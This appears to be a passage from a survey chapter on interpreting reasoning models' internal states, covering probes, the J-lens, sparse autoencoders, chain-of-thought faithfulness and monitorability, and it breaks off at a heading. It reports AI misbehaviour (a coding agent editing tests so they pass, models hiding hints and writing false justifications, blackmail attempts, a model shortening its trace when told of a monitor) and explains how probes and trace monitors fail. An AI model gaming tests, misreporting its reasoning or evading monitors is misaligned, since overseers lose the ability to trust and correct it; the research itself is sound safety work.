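The tools described so far detect particular concepts. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) looked instead for the kind of work a model does in each step, such as recalling a formula, breaking a problem into parts or doing arithmetic. They had three open models solve mathematics problems and used GPT-5 to sort passages from the correct traces into eight such operations. GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 passages.

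They then fitted probes to the activations, using the difference between the averages after reducing each activation to seven dimensions that separate the operations well. The separation was clearest in the middle layers. The following AUC values are averages over the eight operations, with activations averaged over each passage:

| Information available | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the trace | 0.718 | 0.751 |
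| Words in the passage | 0.849 | 0.802 |
| Activations | 0.937 | 0.899 |

Words and position explain much of the probe's performance, but not all of it. Jeong and colleagues also tested passages with vocabulary typical of a different operation, and the probe for Qwen3-8B still scored 0.919. Among passages at similar positions in their traces, it scored at least 0.916. When the same word appeared in passages with different operations, its activations were mixed together in the early layers but separated by operation in the middle layers. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the probe scored almost as well on passages with factual errors (0.955) as on passages without them (0.971), so it detects the type of step much more than its correctness.

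The text-only classifiers were a weak baseline because they counted words and ignored their order, whereas an activation in the middle layers reflects the passage in context. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so a good enough reader could recover them from the text alone. The study shows that the model's states are organized by type of step, but not that they contain information about these steps that is missing from the text.

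The paper's causal test is also limited. Blocking attention from the first token of a passage to the 30 tokens before it made the activation match the operation less well. The representation therefore depends on the preceding text, but the paper does not test whether the model uses the representation to carry out the operation. It describes its analysis as primarily diagnostic.

### When to trust a reading

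Suppose the J-lens lists "cheat" just before the coding agent edits the invoice tests in turn 4. An investigator first needs to know how often this happens elsewhere. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) points out that activations vary between inputs with the same property, so a reading is really a distribution over a set of inputs that somebody chose. A few prompts written by hand are too uniform for this purpose, and a random sample of real text is too loosely defined. A suitable set here would contain many turns in which agents edit tests, some with permission and some without, drawn from different tasks and lengths of run. (Whether a reading keeps the same meaning as a run grows longer needs its own test.)

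The investigator also needs a baseline that uses only the text, like Nisbett and Wilson's observers. Another model can read the same context and predict whether the agent is about to cheat, and the J-lens has to be more accurate than that model over many turns. A commenter on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* had tried such a tool on a specially trained model and concluded that it was "not yet proven better than word counter". A capable model is a more suitable baseline than a word count. In turn 4, the context no longer contains the ban on editing tests, so the baseline model would have little reason to predict "cheat". This makes the J-lens reading at that turn more interesting but also more suspect.

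Agreement between tools is stronger evidence when the tools work differently. In one of Anthropic's audits, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph then showed that features for "ends with 91" were already active at the original problem and influenced the model's answer more than the tool's output did. An NLA and a J-lens would be less independent, since both may miss anything that the model can't put into words.

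The AV writes a different description each time, so an investigator can guard against chance results by sampling several and keeping what recurs across them and at neighbouring tokens. The J-lens always gives the same list for the same activation, but a search over many lists can also produce chance results. The top ten words at 25 layers make 2.5 million entries for a 10,000-token transcript, and "cheat" may well be among them by chance. Counting the hits from the same search on ordinary transcripts gives a baseline for comparison.

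The last check is to change the activations and see whether the behavior changes. In the blackmail test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" from Sonnet 4.5's activations. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. For the coding agent, the investigator would remove the "cheat" direction at turn 4, sample the next action many times, and compare the results with those from removing a random direction of the same size, because any disturbance might change the edit.

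## Does an internal reading keep its meaning as the trace grows?

A direction fitted to short prompts may represent something else late in a long run, because properties that always occurred together in the short prompts can occur separately later. For example, the true answer to a simple factual question is nearly always the answer the model would give. A probe trained on such questions may have learned to detect either truth or whatever answer fits the model's current role, and testing it on more short questions won't show which.

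### Facts that change sides

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this on Gemma 3 27B. They wrote generic yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and fed each one to the model with both possible answers. They then trained a linear probe on the activation at the word "Yes" or "No" to predict whether the answer was correct. To see whether the probe still worked later in a conversation, they appended new questions at different points and computed

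$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^+$ the correct answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ the wrong one. A negative margin means that, overall, the probe scores wrong answers as more factual than correct ones.

A simple prompt broke the first version of the probe. After the user announced that it was "opposite day" and two exchanges with false answers followed, the margin became negative. A direction for ethics also flipped. The researchers therefore added correctly labelled opposite-day examples to the training set, so that the probe could no longer rely on which answer the prompt called for.

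The improved probe failed in two longer conversations, one about a chatbot's consciousness and one in which a chatbot explains chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. It still worked for generic facts, but the margin became negative for questions about the conversation's own topic. Gemma's answers changed too. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on generic facts only fell from 99% to 95%. (What counts as a correct answer about a chatbot's consciousness is debatable, so the chakra result is the clearer one.)

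Gemma wrote neither conversation, but the result was similar when it wrote its own replies to the questions about consciousness. In a scripted debate between two models, the margin rose and fell depending on which side was being argued. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think the changes reflect the role the model is playing rather than a lasting change in what it "believes".

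A lie detector built on this probe would accept false statements on the topic where the conversation had gone wrong. Changing its threshold wouldn't help, because the margin compares two answers at the same point, so a shift that affects both equally cancels out. Steering can fail in the same way. A direction that pushed Gemma towards "yes" in an empty context pushed it towards "no" after the chakra conversation, though not after the consciousness conversation.

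The researchers used only a few conversations, some of them extreme. But Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, found a similar reversal in ordinary tasks. They trained probes on single questions to detect missing information, then applied them to 423 conversations in which a user revealed a task piece by piece. In the middle and late layers of three of the four models, the AUC was between 0.20 and 0.55, and a value well below 0.5 means the probes tend to rank cases in reverse. Probes retrained on the conversations reached about 0.93, but a classifier that only counted the user's words did equally well, so the result doesn't show that the activations add any information beyond the text.

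Some readings are more stable. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) compared the benefit of a trained linear readout at turns 1 and 15. The benefit changed by less than 0.02 in two of three models and by 0.053 in the third, just over the preset limit of 0.05. However, the benefit could stay constant even if the best direction for the readout moved.

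### Drift away from the assistant

Researchers can follow one internal coordinate from turn to turn instead of testing whether a probe still works. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer questions as 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and as the default assistant. They subtracted the characters' average activation from the default assistant's and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

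They then had another model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns and measured where each reply fell on the axis. Replies about coding and writing stayed in the assistant's normal range. Replies in therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI moved much further from that range. In a separate test, the position of a first reply on the axis correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often the model gave a harmful answer in the next turn.

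The models may mostly have been reacting to the latest message, rather than changing gradually as the word "drift" suggests. The content of that message explained 53 to 77% of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. Earlier turns could still have had an indirect effect, because the messages depended on the conversation so far.

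Lu and colleagues also limited the drift by capping activations:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0),$$

where $v$ is the axis, $\langle h, v\rangle$ the activation's position along it and $\tau$ the lowest position allowed. If $v$ has length 1, $\tau$ is 5 and the activation is at 3, the formula moves it to 5, while an activation at 6 stays where it is. With suitable settings, capping reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on four ability tests. It assumes that the axis means the same thing at every turn, which the reversed steering in the chakra conversation gives some reason to doubt.

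For agents, the best evidence so far is behavioural. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied the context at 12 points of a real coding session with 9,643 agent steps and asked each copy unrelated questions, such as its favourite programming language. As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of equal length. On a scale from 0 to 3 for assistant-like answers, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 lower after the real session than after the filler. The gap was often present at the first point measured and did not grow steadily. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the cause seems to be agent work in general rather than one session's history.

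This seems to conflict with the finding that coding keeps models close to the assistant. But Lu's team measured activations while the models were helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues asked personal questions afterwards. Their contexts were only about 30,000 characters long, so the results don't show what happens in much longer ones. Measuring the Assistant Axis in the same sessions would help explain the difference.

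### The shape of a reasoning path

Researchers can also follow the whole activation. In *The Geometry of Thought* (January 2026), Samuel Anderson treats a reasoning trace as a path $(h_0, h_1, \dots, h_T)$, where $h_t$ is the final-layer activation at token *t*. The study compares more than 25,000 traces from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. One measure is the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation among the points. Another, alignment, is the average cosine similarity between each path's displacement, $h_T - h_0$, and the average displacement of all paths. Alignment is 1 if all the displacements point the same way.

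For legal problems, the larger model needed 274 dimensions instead of 501, and alignment rose from 0.72 to 0.94. The number of dimensions hardly changed for science and mathematics. Anderson concludes that scale reorganizes legal reasoning into a few standard routes. But mathematics gave exactly 501 dimensions in both models, as did law in the smaller one, so the measurement may have had a ceiling. High alignment could also come from legal answers that begin and end in similar formats.

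In every subject, successive steps along the path had an average cosine similarity of about −0.4. Anderson suggests that attention and feed-forward layers push in opposite directions, but unrelated points would give almost the same number. Suppose each $h_t$ is an independent draw from the same distribution, with total variance $\sigma^2$. The steps $h_{t+1} - h_t$ and $h_{t+2} - h_{t+1}$ share the point $h_{t+1}$ with opposite signs, so their expected dot product is $-\sigma^2$, while each has an expected squared length of $2\sigma^2$. In a high-dimensional space, their cosine similarity is therefore close to −0.5. The negative similarity may show little more than that final-layer activations change a lot from one token to the next.

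Anderson also trained a network to predict the end of a legal path from its start and first step. A trained decoder got the right answer from this prediction in 63.6% of unseen cases, about 10 percentage points above the baselines, so the start of a path contains some information about its end. But the geometry doesn't show which fact or earlier step influenced the model, and two paths with the same shape could carry different content. To explain a path, researchers still need to assign meanings to its directions and test them by intervention.

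### Features that last

SAEs can supply such meanings, but the standard version handles each token separately. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that its training objective amounts to assuming that the features at one token are independent of those at earlier tokens, and that about the same number of features is needed at every position. Real activations fit neither assumption. Their dimensionality increased with position, and the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of an activation's variance. A state that lasts for 500 tokens also incurs the sparsity penalty 500 times, which favors splitting it into features tied to particular words.

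Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into a part that can be predicted from earlier activations and a part that is new:

$$\min_{D,z}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\lVert h_t - D(z_t^{\text{pred}} + z_t^{\text{new}})\rVert^2 + \lambda R(z_t^{\text{new}})\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the dictionary of feature directions, and a small attention layer computes $z_t^{\text{pred}}$ from the preceding context. The penalty $R$ applies only to $z_t^{\text{new}}$, so a lasting state adds nothing to the penalty once the context predicts it. The method reconstructed activations about as well as standard SAEs. In stories, the predictable part grouped tokens by event, while standard SAEs mostly grouped them by word. But the predictable part can use many features at once, so an investigator doesn't get a short list to read. The dialogue test covered only the first 350 tokens of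 each conversation.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the short list. They reserve 20% of the features for high-level content and train these to be similar at neighbouring tokens:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i} E_i - \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i}\big(\ln p_i + \ln p'_i\big), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s(u_i, w_i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(u_i, w_j)}}.$$

Here $E_i$ is the reconstruction error for example *i* in a batch of *N*, $u_i$ contains the high-level features at one of its tokens, $w_i$ contains those at the previous token, and $s$ is cosine similarity. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much smoothness counts, and $p'_i$ is the same fraction with the two tokens swapped. The numerator rewards similarity to the previous token, and the denominator penalizes similarity to other examples, which stops the features from becoming constant.

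When Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated texts, the most active features mostly switched at the joins. A few stayed active into the next text, perhaps because the model retained earlier context. But since the training rewards smoothness, a smooth feature is weak evidence that the model's own state was steady. A brief event, such as the coding agent's decision to edit the tests, may appear only among the low-level features or not at all. Both methods use a fixed dictionary, so neither would detect a change in a direction's meaning like the one in the chakra conversation.

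### Probes on a million tokens

Length can also cause trouble when a direction keeps its meaning. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts and conversations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then placed such requests in very long prompts filled with computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

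| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention-weighted, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

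The two linear probes use the same training method but combine the token scores differently. The direction evidently still detected the request, but averaging the scores weakened the signal. Taking the highest average over ten-token windows worked almost as well as training on long prompts, which took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. This is encouraging for monitors, but the extra text was only code around a request and did not put the model in a new role.

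### Recalibrating by position

In other cases, the average activation shifts. Suppose a probe has the weights (0.6, 0.8), and harmless activations early in a run average (0, 0). The probe's scores on them average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. By turn 100, the average harmless activation has moved to (1, 1), for reasons unrelated to what the probe is meant to detect. The average score is now 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, and the same threshold flags 17.6% of harmless activations.

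To correct this, a researcher can collect harmless runs, find the mean $\mu_b$ and standard deviation $\sigma_b$ of the scores in each range of positions *b*, and replace the score $s$ with $(s - \mu_b)/\sigma_b$. In the example, this raises the threshold at turn 100 to 3.73 and brings false alarms back to 1%. The share of real cases the probe still catches depends on how their scores have changed. If real cases had an average score of 3 early in the run, the probe caught 75% of them at that stage.

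| Real cases at turn 100 | Average score | Caught at 2.33 | Caught at 3.73 | AUC at turn 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted along with harmless ones | 4.4 | 98% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Closer to harmless ones | 2.4 | 53% | 9% | 0.76 |
| Now below harmless ones | 0.4 | 3% | 0.04% | 0.24 |

Recalibration fully repairs only the first case. In the other two, it still reduces false alarms, which could make the monitor seem reliable while it misses nearly everything. It can't change the AUC at a given position because it doesn't reorder the scores there. To fix these two cases, the researcher needs new labelled examples from late turns, and possibly a new direction.

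The reference runs also have to be of the right kind. *Model vs. User* (2026) standardizes probe scores at every turn with the mean and spread of the training set, which makes different probes comparable but doesn't remove a shift that develops later. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding*, do calibrate by position, although they monitor uncertainty and repetition in the output and not activations. They compare each score with *n* reference scores from the same range of positions:

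$$q = \frac{1 + \text{number of reference scores at least as high}}{n + 1}.$$

A small *q* means the score is unusually high for that position, and their monitor accumulates this evidence over time. When they moved to a harder set of mathematics problems and recalibrated, the threshold that kept alarms just under 5% on development traces rose from 11.4 to 47.7. Position was evidently not the only thing that mattered. On the Assistant Axis, too, turn 15 of a therapy conversation differs from turn 15 of a coding session. (Position is also ambiguous after a context compaction, when a late turn may have a short context.)

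If agents really do take more shortcuts late in a run, recalibration will treat part of the real signal as normal unless someone removes the turns with shortcuts from the reference runs. To check the probe itself, an investigator can copy the run at a late turn, add statements whose truth is known, and score them with the probe. Some of these statements should be about the subject of the run, because a check based only on general knowledge would have missed the reversal in the chakra conversation.

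## Does the written reasoning match the internal state?

Before the coding agent edited the two invoice tests in turn 4, it wrote that they still expected the old date order. That sentence may have been part of the computation, so that the model would have acted differently without it. It may instead have been a report of a choice the model had already made in its activations, and such a report can be true, false or incomplete. Or it may have had little to do with the edit, because models also write what usually appears at such a point.

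One trace can contain all three kinds of text, and they look alike to a reader. To tell them apart, researchers change the text to see whether the answer changes, and they examine the activations from before the text appeared.

| Role of the text | Effect of removing or altering it | Activations before the text |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | The answer often changes | Don't yet contain the answer |
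| Report | The answer usually stays the same | Contain the answer and its causes, which the text may omit |
| Little bearing on the answer | The answer stays the same | Contain nothing that the text describes, or an answer that it ignores |

An unchanged answer isn't conclusive, because a model may regenerate a deleted idea or solve the problem again without it.

### Hints that models don't mention

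The best-known test of whether traces report what influenced an answer comes from Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A or a note that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude's traces mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

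Training on harder problems, where the trace should be more useful, raised these rates at first, but they levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to choose them in over 99% of cases, but in most test environments it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. It often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead.

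These results show that traces can leave out a decisive cause. They are weaker evidence on whether a model could hide a long chain of reasoning, because using a hint takes very little work and, as Anthropic points out, the questions didn't require a written trace. The hint may also have acted through many small choices, as in the transplant experiment in *Thought Branches*. In that case, the model would have no single event to report.

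The percentages are now dated. Newer Claude models follow wrong hints less often than the 2025 models did, but they still follow some. The measured rates also depend on which model is the judge, since an older and a newer Claude model can disagree about whether the same R1 trace relied on a hint. For the newest closed models, outside researchers see only a summary of the trace, so they can't produce comparable figures.

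### Answers before the reasoning

A probe can test whether a model has an answer before it writes anything. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models four kinds of yes/no questions. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and a probe on the activation at the colon predicted the answer the model would give after reasoning. The gains in the last column are averages over the five models, calculated from the published accuracies.

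| Task | AUC of the probe | Gain in accuracy from written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.2 points |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99 to 1.00 | −0.2 points |
| Judging claims about sport | 0.81 to 0.96 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 9.7 points |

On the first two tasks, the reasoning was mostly unnecessary. The logical deduction results instead fit a model that works out much of the answer as it writes. The sports questions fit neither pattern, since the probe did well even though reasoning helped about as much as it did on logical deduction. Reasoning can therefore help even when the answer is fairly easy to predict in advance.

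Cox and colleagues then replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. But when they substituted reasoning that supported the opposite answer, 52 to 78% of the answers about anachronisms changed, although the probe had been almost perfect on that task. The models evidently had an early answer, but opposing reasoning could easily change it.

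To test causation, the researchers steered the models along the probe's direction while the models wrote. This flipped more answers than steering by the same amount in random directions. Some steered traces contained an invented premise, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player", and others reached a conclusion that contradicted correct premises. But a judging model classed 108 of 200 sampled traces with flipped answers as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, so in many cases steering may just have damaged the reasoning. The researchers also steered at the tokens of the final answer, which could have changed the answer without affecting any earlier decision.

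The results were much weaker for gpt-oss-20b, the one reasoning model in the study. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect on every task. The findings on early answers are therefore strongest for models without special training in reasoning.

### Reasoning that continues after the answer

Reasoning models may still settle on an answer partway through and keep writing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They compared a probe with a monitor, another model that read the trace so far and judged whether it had indicated an answer. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, so they used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each earlier token.

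On MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe could predict R1's final answer almost from the start, long before the monitor could. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the monitor both began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between the two rates of improvement. For R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The two benchmarks differed less for gpt-oss-120b, with gaps of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA.

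They describe expressions of doubt and sudden realizations as occurring "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts, but their figures show a weaker association. In R1's traces on MMLU, such remarks appeared in 2.0% of steps when the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout and in 4.5% otherwise, so a written doubt is weak evidence of real uncertainty.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces after each sentence and made the model answer at once. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary:

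$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1}),$$

where $p_i$ is the model's confidence in whatever answer it gives after sentence *i*. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 43 to 68% of the tokens in that model's traces, depending on the dataset, but often after only 13 to 23% in Gemma 4's.

This seems to conflict with the gradual changes that Du and colleagues found by resampling. But even when the result of a calculation is already likely, confidence in an immediate answer may well jump at the line that completes the calculation. Scalena and colleagues also kept only traces in which reasoning raised confidence by at least 0.5, which favours large jumps.

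One experiment tested whether the text after the boundary matters by changing some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition problems, each by up to 5. In one condition, the changed numbers came after the boundary. In the other, they came before it, and everything after the boundary was removed.

| Share of numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after it |
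|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary is clearly part of the computation. The later text matters much less, but the paper's claim that it has "little to no impact" is too strong, because changing half of the numbers in it altered 28% of the answers. The measure also understates how useful checking is. Researchers know the final answer when they locate the boundary, and a check that overturned an earlier answer would probably have caused its own jump and moved the boundary, so the checks that remain after it are mostly those that found nothing wrong.

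In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on seven benchmarks with a cruder measure. They counted a model as committed when the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and compared this with whether the answer had appeared in the text. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps, but unrelated labels would agree on 50% if each were positive half the time. Of the mismatches they detected, 58% were steps at which the internal signal had stopped changing while the text continued. As a check, they report that the committed answer never changes during these steps, but this follows largely from how they defined the steps. Replacing the text of these steps is a better test, and it changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

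### A decision, a guess or the next word?

An answer that a probe can read early may be a guess that the model later revises. If this happened often, stopping at the early answer would lower accuracy. Boppana and colleagues tested this with R1 on MMLU by taking the probe's answer as soon as the probe was 95% confident. This kept 97% of the original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens, so most of the confident early answers to easy questions needed no revision. But in one trace, R1 was about 90% confident in an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38 it identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched answers.

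Scalena and colleagues found guesses that the model later abandoned in many of gpt-oss-20b's traces on mathematics. The model gave these guesses an average probability of 0.69 before abandoning them. Traces with such a guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those without. High confidence at one point in a trace is therefore not enough to show that the model has settled on an answer.

A probe may also detect the word that the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several named candidates. They took the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, and trained one probe to predict that name and another to predict the final answer. They compared the probes after subtracting what guessing would achieve:

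$$\Delta = \big[\text{Acc}(\text{next name}) - \text{chance}\big] - \big[\text{Acc}(\text{final answer}) - \text{chance}\big].$$

For Qwen3.5-4B, this is (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186), or about 0.70. The probe could read the next name from the activations almost perfectly, but could hardly read the final answer at all. Near the end of the trace, the same kind of probe read the final answer with an accuracy of 0.182 sixteen tokens before the model wrote it and 0.857 one token before. Someone who saw only the 0.857 might conclude that the model had already decided on its answer, when it was only about to write the word.

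Han and colleagues found the reverse when they tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option, even before the trace had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it wasn't simply detecting the correct answer. The results may differ because a model has to work out the solution to a puzzle but can often recall the answer to an MMLU question. However, the model, task, probe and positions all changed between the two experiments, and an attempt to separate their effects failed because some probes didn't train properly.

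The causal tests were also inconclusive. Copying the activation from just before one name to just before another changed the next name in 70% of cases but the final answer in only 0.5%. This suggests that the next name and the final answer are separate, but the test was exploratory and came after the planned steering experiment had failed.

### Moving states out of failed traces

If a model's written reasoning can differ from its internal state, the activations behind a wrong answer might still contain the information needed for the right one. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas tested this in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (April 2026), using 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve each problem step by step and saved the activations. In a second run, they told the model to give only the answer, replaced the activation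 at the last token of the prompt with one from the first run, and let the model continue.

Llama's accuracy was 84.6% with written steps and 8.7% without them. At least one transferred activation led to the correct answer for 99.5% of the problems, including all but six of the about 200 that Llama had failed with written steps.

The 99.5% is less impressive given how many activations the researchers tried. Testing 17 layers at each token of a 150-token trace gives 2,550 attempts. If each had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed for 99.4% of problems. The success rate of single transfers, which is more informative, ranged from 18 to 35% depending on the model and layer, well above the accuracy of Llama's direct answers. When the researchers replaced successful activations with random vectors of the same size, only 20.7% of those transfers still worked, so the content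 of the activation mattered in most cases.

However, instead of supplying the solution, the transferred activation may have put the model back into step-by-step mode, after which it solved the problem afresh. Activations from the first quarter of Llama's traces worked 33.6% of the time and those from the last quarter 22.0%, even though the model had done more of the working by then. Activations from verbs worked 41.8% of the time, compared with 19.2% for those from the results of calculations, and they more often led the model to write out its steps. Transferring activations from a trace about a different problem would help distinguish the two explanations. The experiment shows that a failed run contains states from which the model can still succeed, but not that the model had already found the answer.

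### Reasoning without text

Some models do their intermediate reasoning without writing it out. In the usual design, the model feeds its final-layer activation back in as the next input instead of sampling a token, and repeats this several times before it answers. These steps produce no text to compare with the internal state, so researchers have to rely on probes and interventions.

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied a three-layer model of this kind on problems with known intermediate values. The model starts from the first number, and at each step multiplies the current value by the next number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 7 and 4, the values are 3, 22 and 39. The last value is 39 because 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which leaves a remainder of 39.

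With three inputs, the logit lens could read the middle value (22 in the example) at all six hidden steps. To see where the model used it, Liang and Pan altered the second input and then restored the original activation at one position at a time. Restoring it just before the hidden steps brought accuracy back to 100%, but restoring it at the third hidden step or later had no effect. Some later copies were still usable, because when the model could read only one hidden step, any of the first four recovered most of its accuracy. Restoring a later copy probably failed because the model could still read the altered earlier ones.

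With five or more inputs, the researchers could usually read only the last one or two intermediate values. The model may have been able to skip earlier ones because taking the remainder after division by 50 often discards information. For example, multiplying either 1 or 6 by 10 leaves a remainder of 10. Dividing by a prime number preserves that information unless the multiplier is zero. When the researchers used a prime, accuracy fell and the intermediate values became hard or impossible to read. A model with hidden steps may therefore not go through the steps a person would write.

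Larger models also give mixed results. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, tested models with up to 8 billion parameters and describe the hidden vectors as faithful encodings of reasoning steps. A simple linear conversion recovered much of the corresponding written steps from them. But removing all the hidden vectors changed only 10.7% of the answers. Replacing them with those from another problem changed 2.5%, while replacing a written trace in the same way changed 95%. Small edits aimed at the correct answer changed up to 24%, so the vectors can influence the answer, but in most cases the model seems not to have needed them.

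### Can models control what they write?

A monitor that reads traces is less useful if a model can leave out incriminating content at will. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described a test of this ability, termed "controllability". Researchers gave 13 reasoning models more than 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. The frontier models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often noted in their traces that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. According to the accompanying paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed only 5% of instructions such as to reason about genetics without using the word "chromosome".

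Larger models complied somewhat more often, but compliance fell when models reasoned for longer. In one open model, it fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance slightly.

OpenAI acknowledges that following such instructions is only a proxy for hiding a bad motive. The result is also weak evidence about omissions that need no deliberate control. In the hint experiments, the models usually left out the hint even though nobody had asked them to.

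### Harder to monitor

Figures for a later model are less reassuring. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a controllability score of 60.9%, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the news site Forkast. Astra's system card reports "a substantial decrease" in monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the trace. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, Astra's monitorability score was lower than Sol's at most output lengths, so shorter traces don't fully explain the decline. Gizmodo quotes the card's finding that, in one evaluation, merely telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its trace disproportionately.

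In its safety overview, OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, based largely on tests in which it instructed the model to do so. It has found no sign that the model hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and it considers the risk largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. Astra was also less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The evidence shows that Astra has a greater ability to evade monitors, but it doesn't show that Astra does so in ordinary use.

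Forkast links the decline to recurrent depth, which lets a model run the same layers several times before producing a token. More of a long calculation could then happen without passing through the text, which would weaken one of the main reasons to expect traces to be informative. Claude Mythos 5.2's improved ability to solve problems without written reasoning raises a similar concern.

Researchers can measure how much a model depends on its written reasoning by making it answer without a trace. If it fails without a trace but succeeds with one, at least some of the necessary computation passes through the text, even if the text doesn't describe it openly. If it succeeds without a trace, a monitor can't count on the reasoning appearing in one. The coding agent could probably choose to edit the two failing tests without a trace, because that choice takes little calculation.

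## Do internal states predict and cause an agent's actions?

If the coding agent can choose to edit the two tests without writing down why, a monitor that reads its activations might still give a warning before the edit. For this, the activations only have to predict the edit. An investigator who wants to explain the edit also needs evidence that the activations helped cause it, because a state can predict an action without affecting it.

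### Probes for reward hacking

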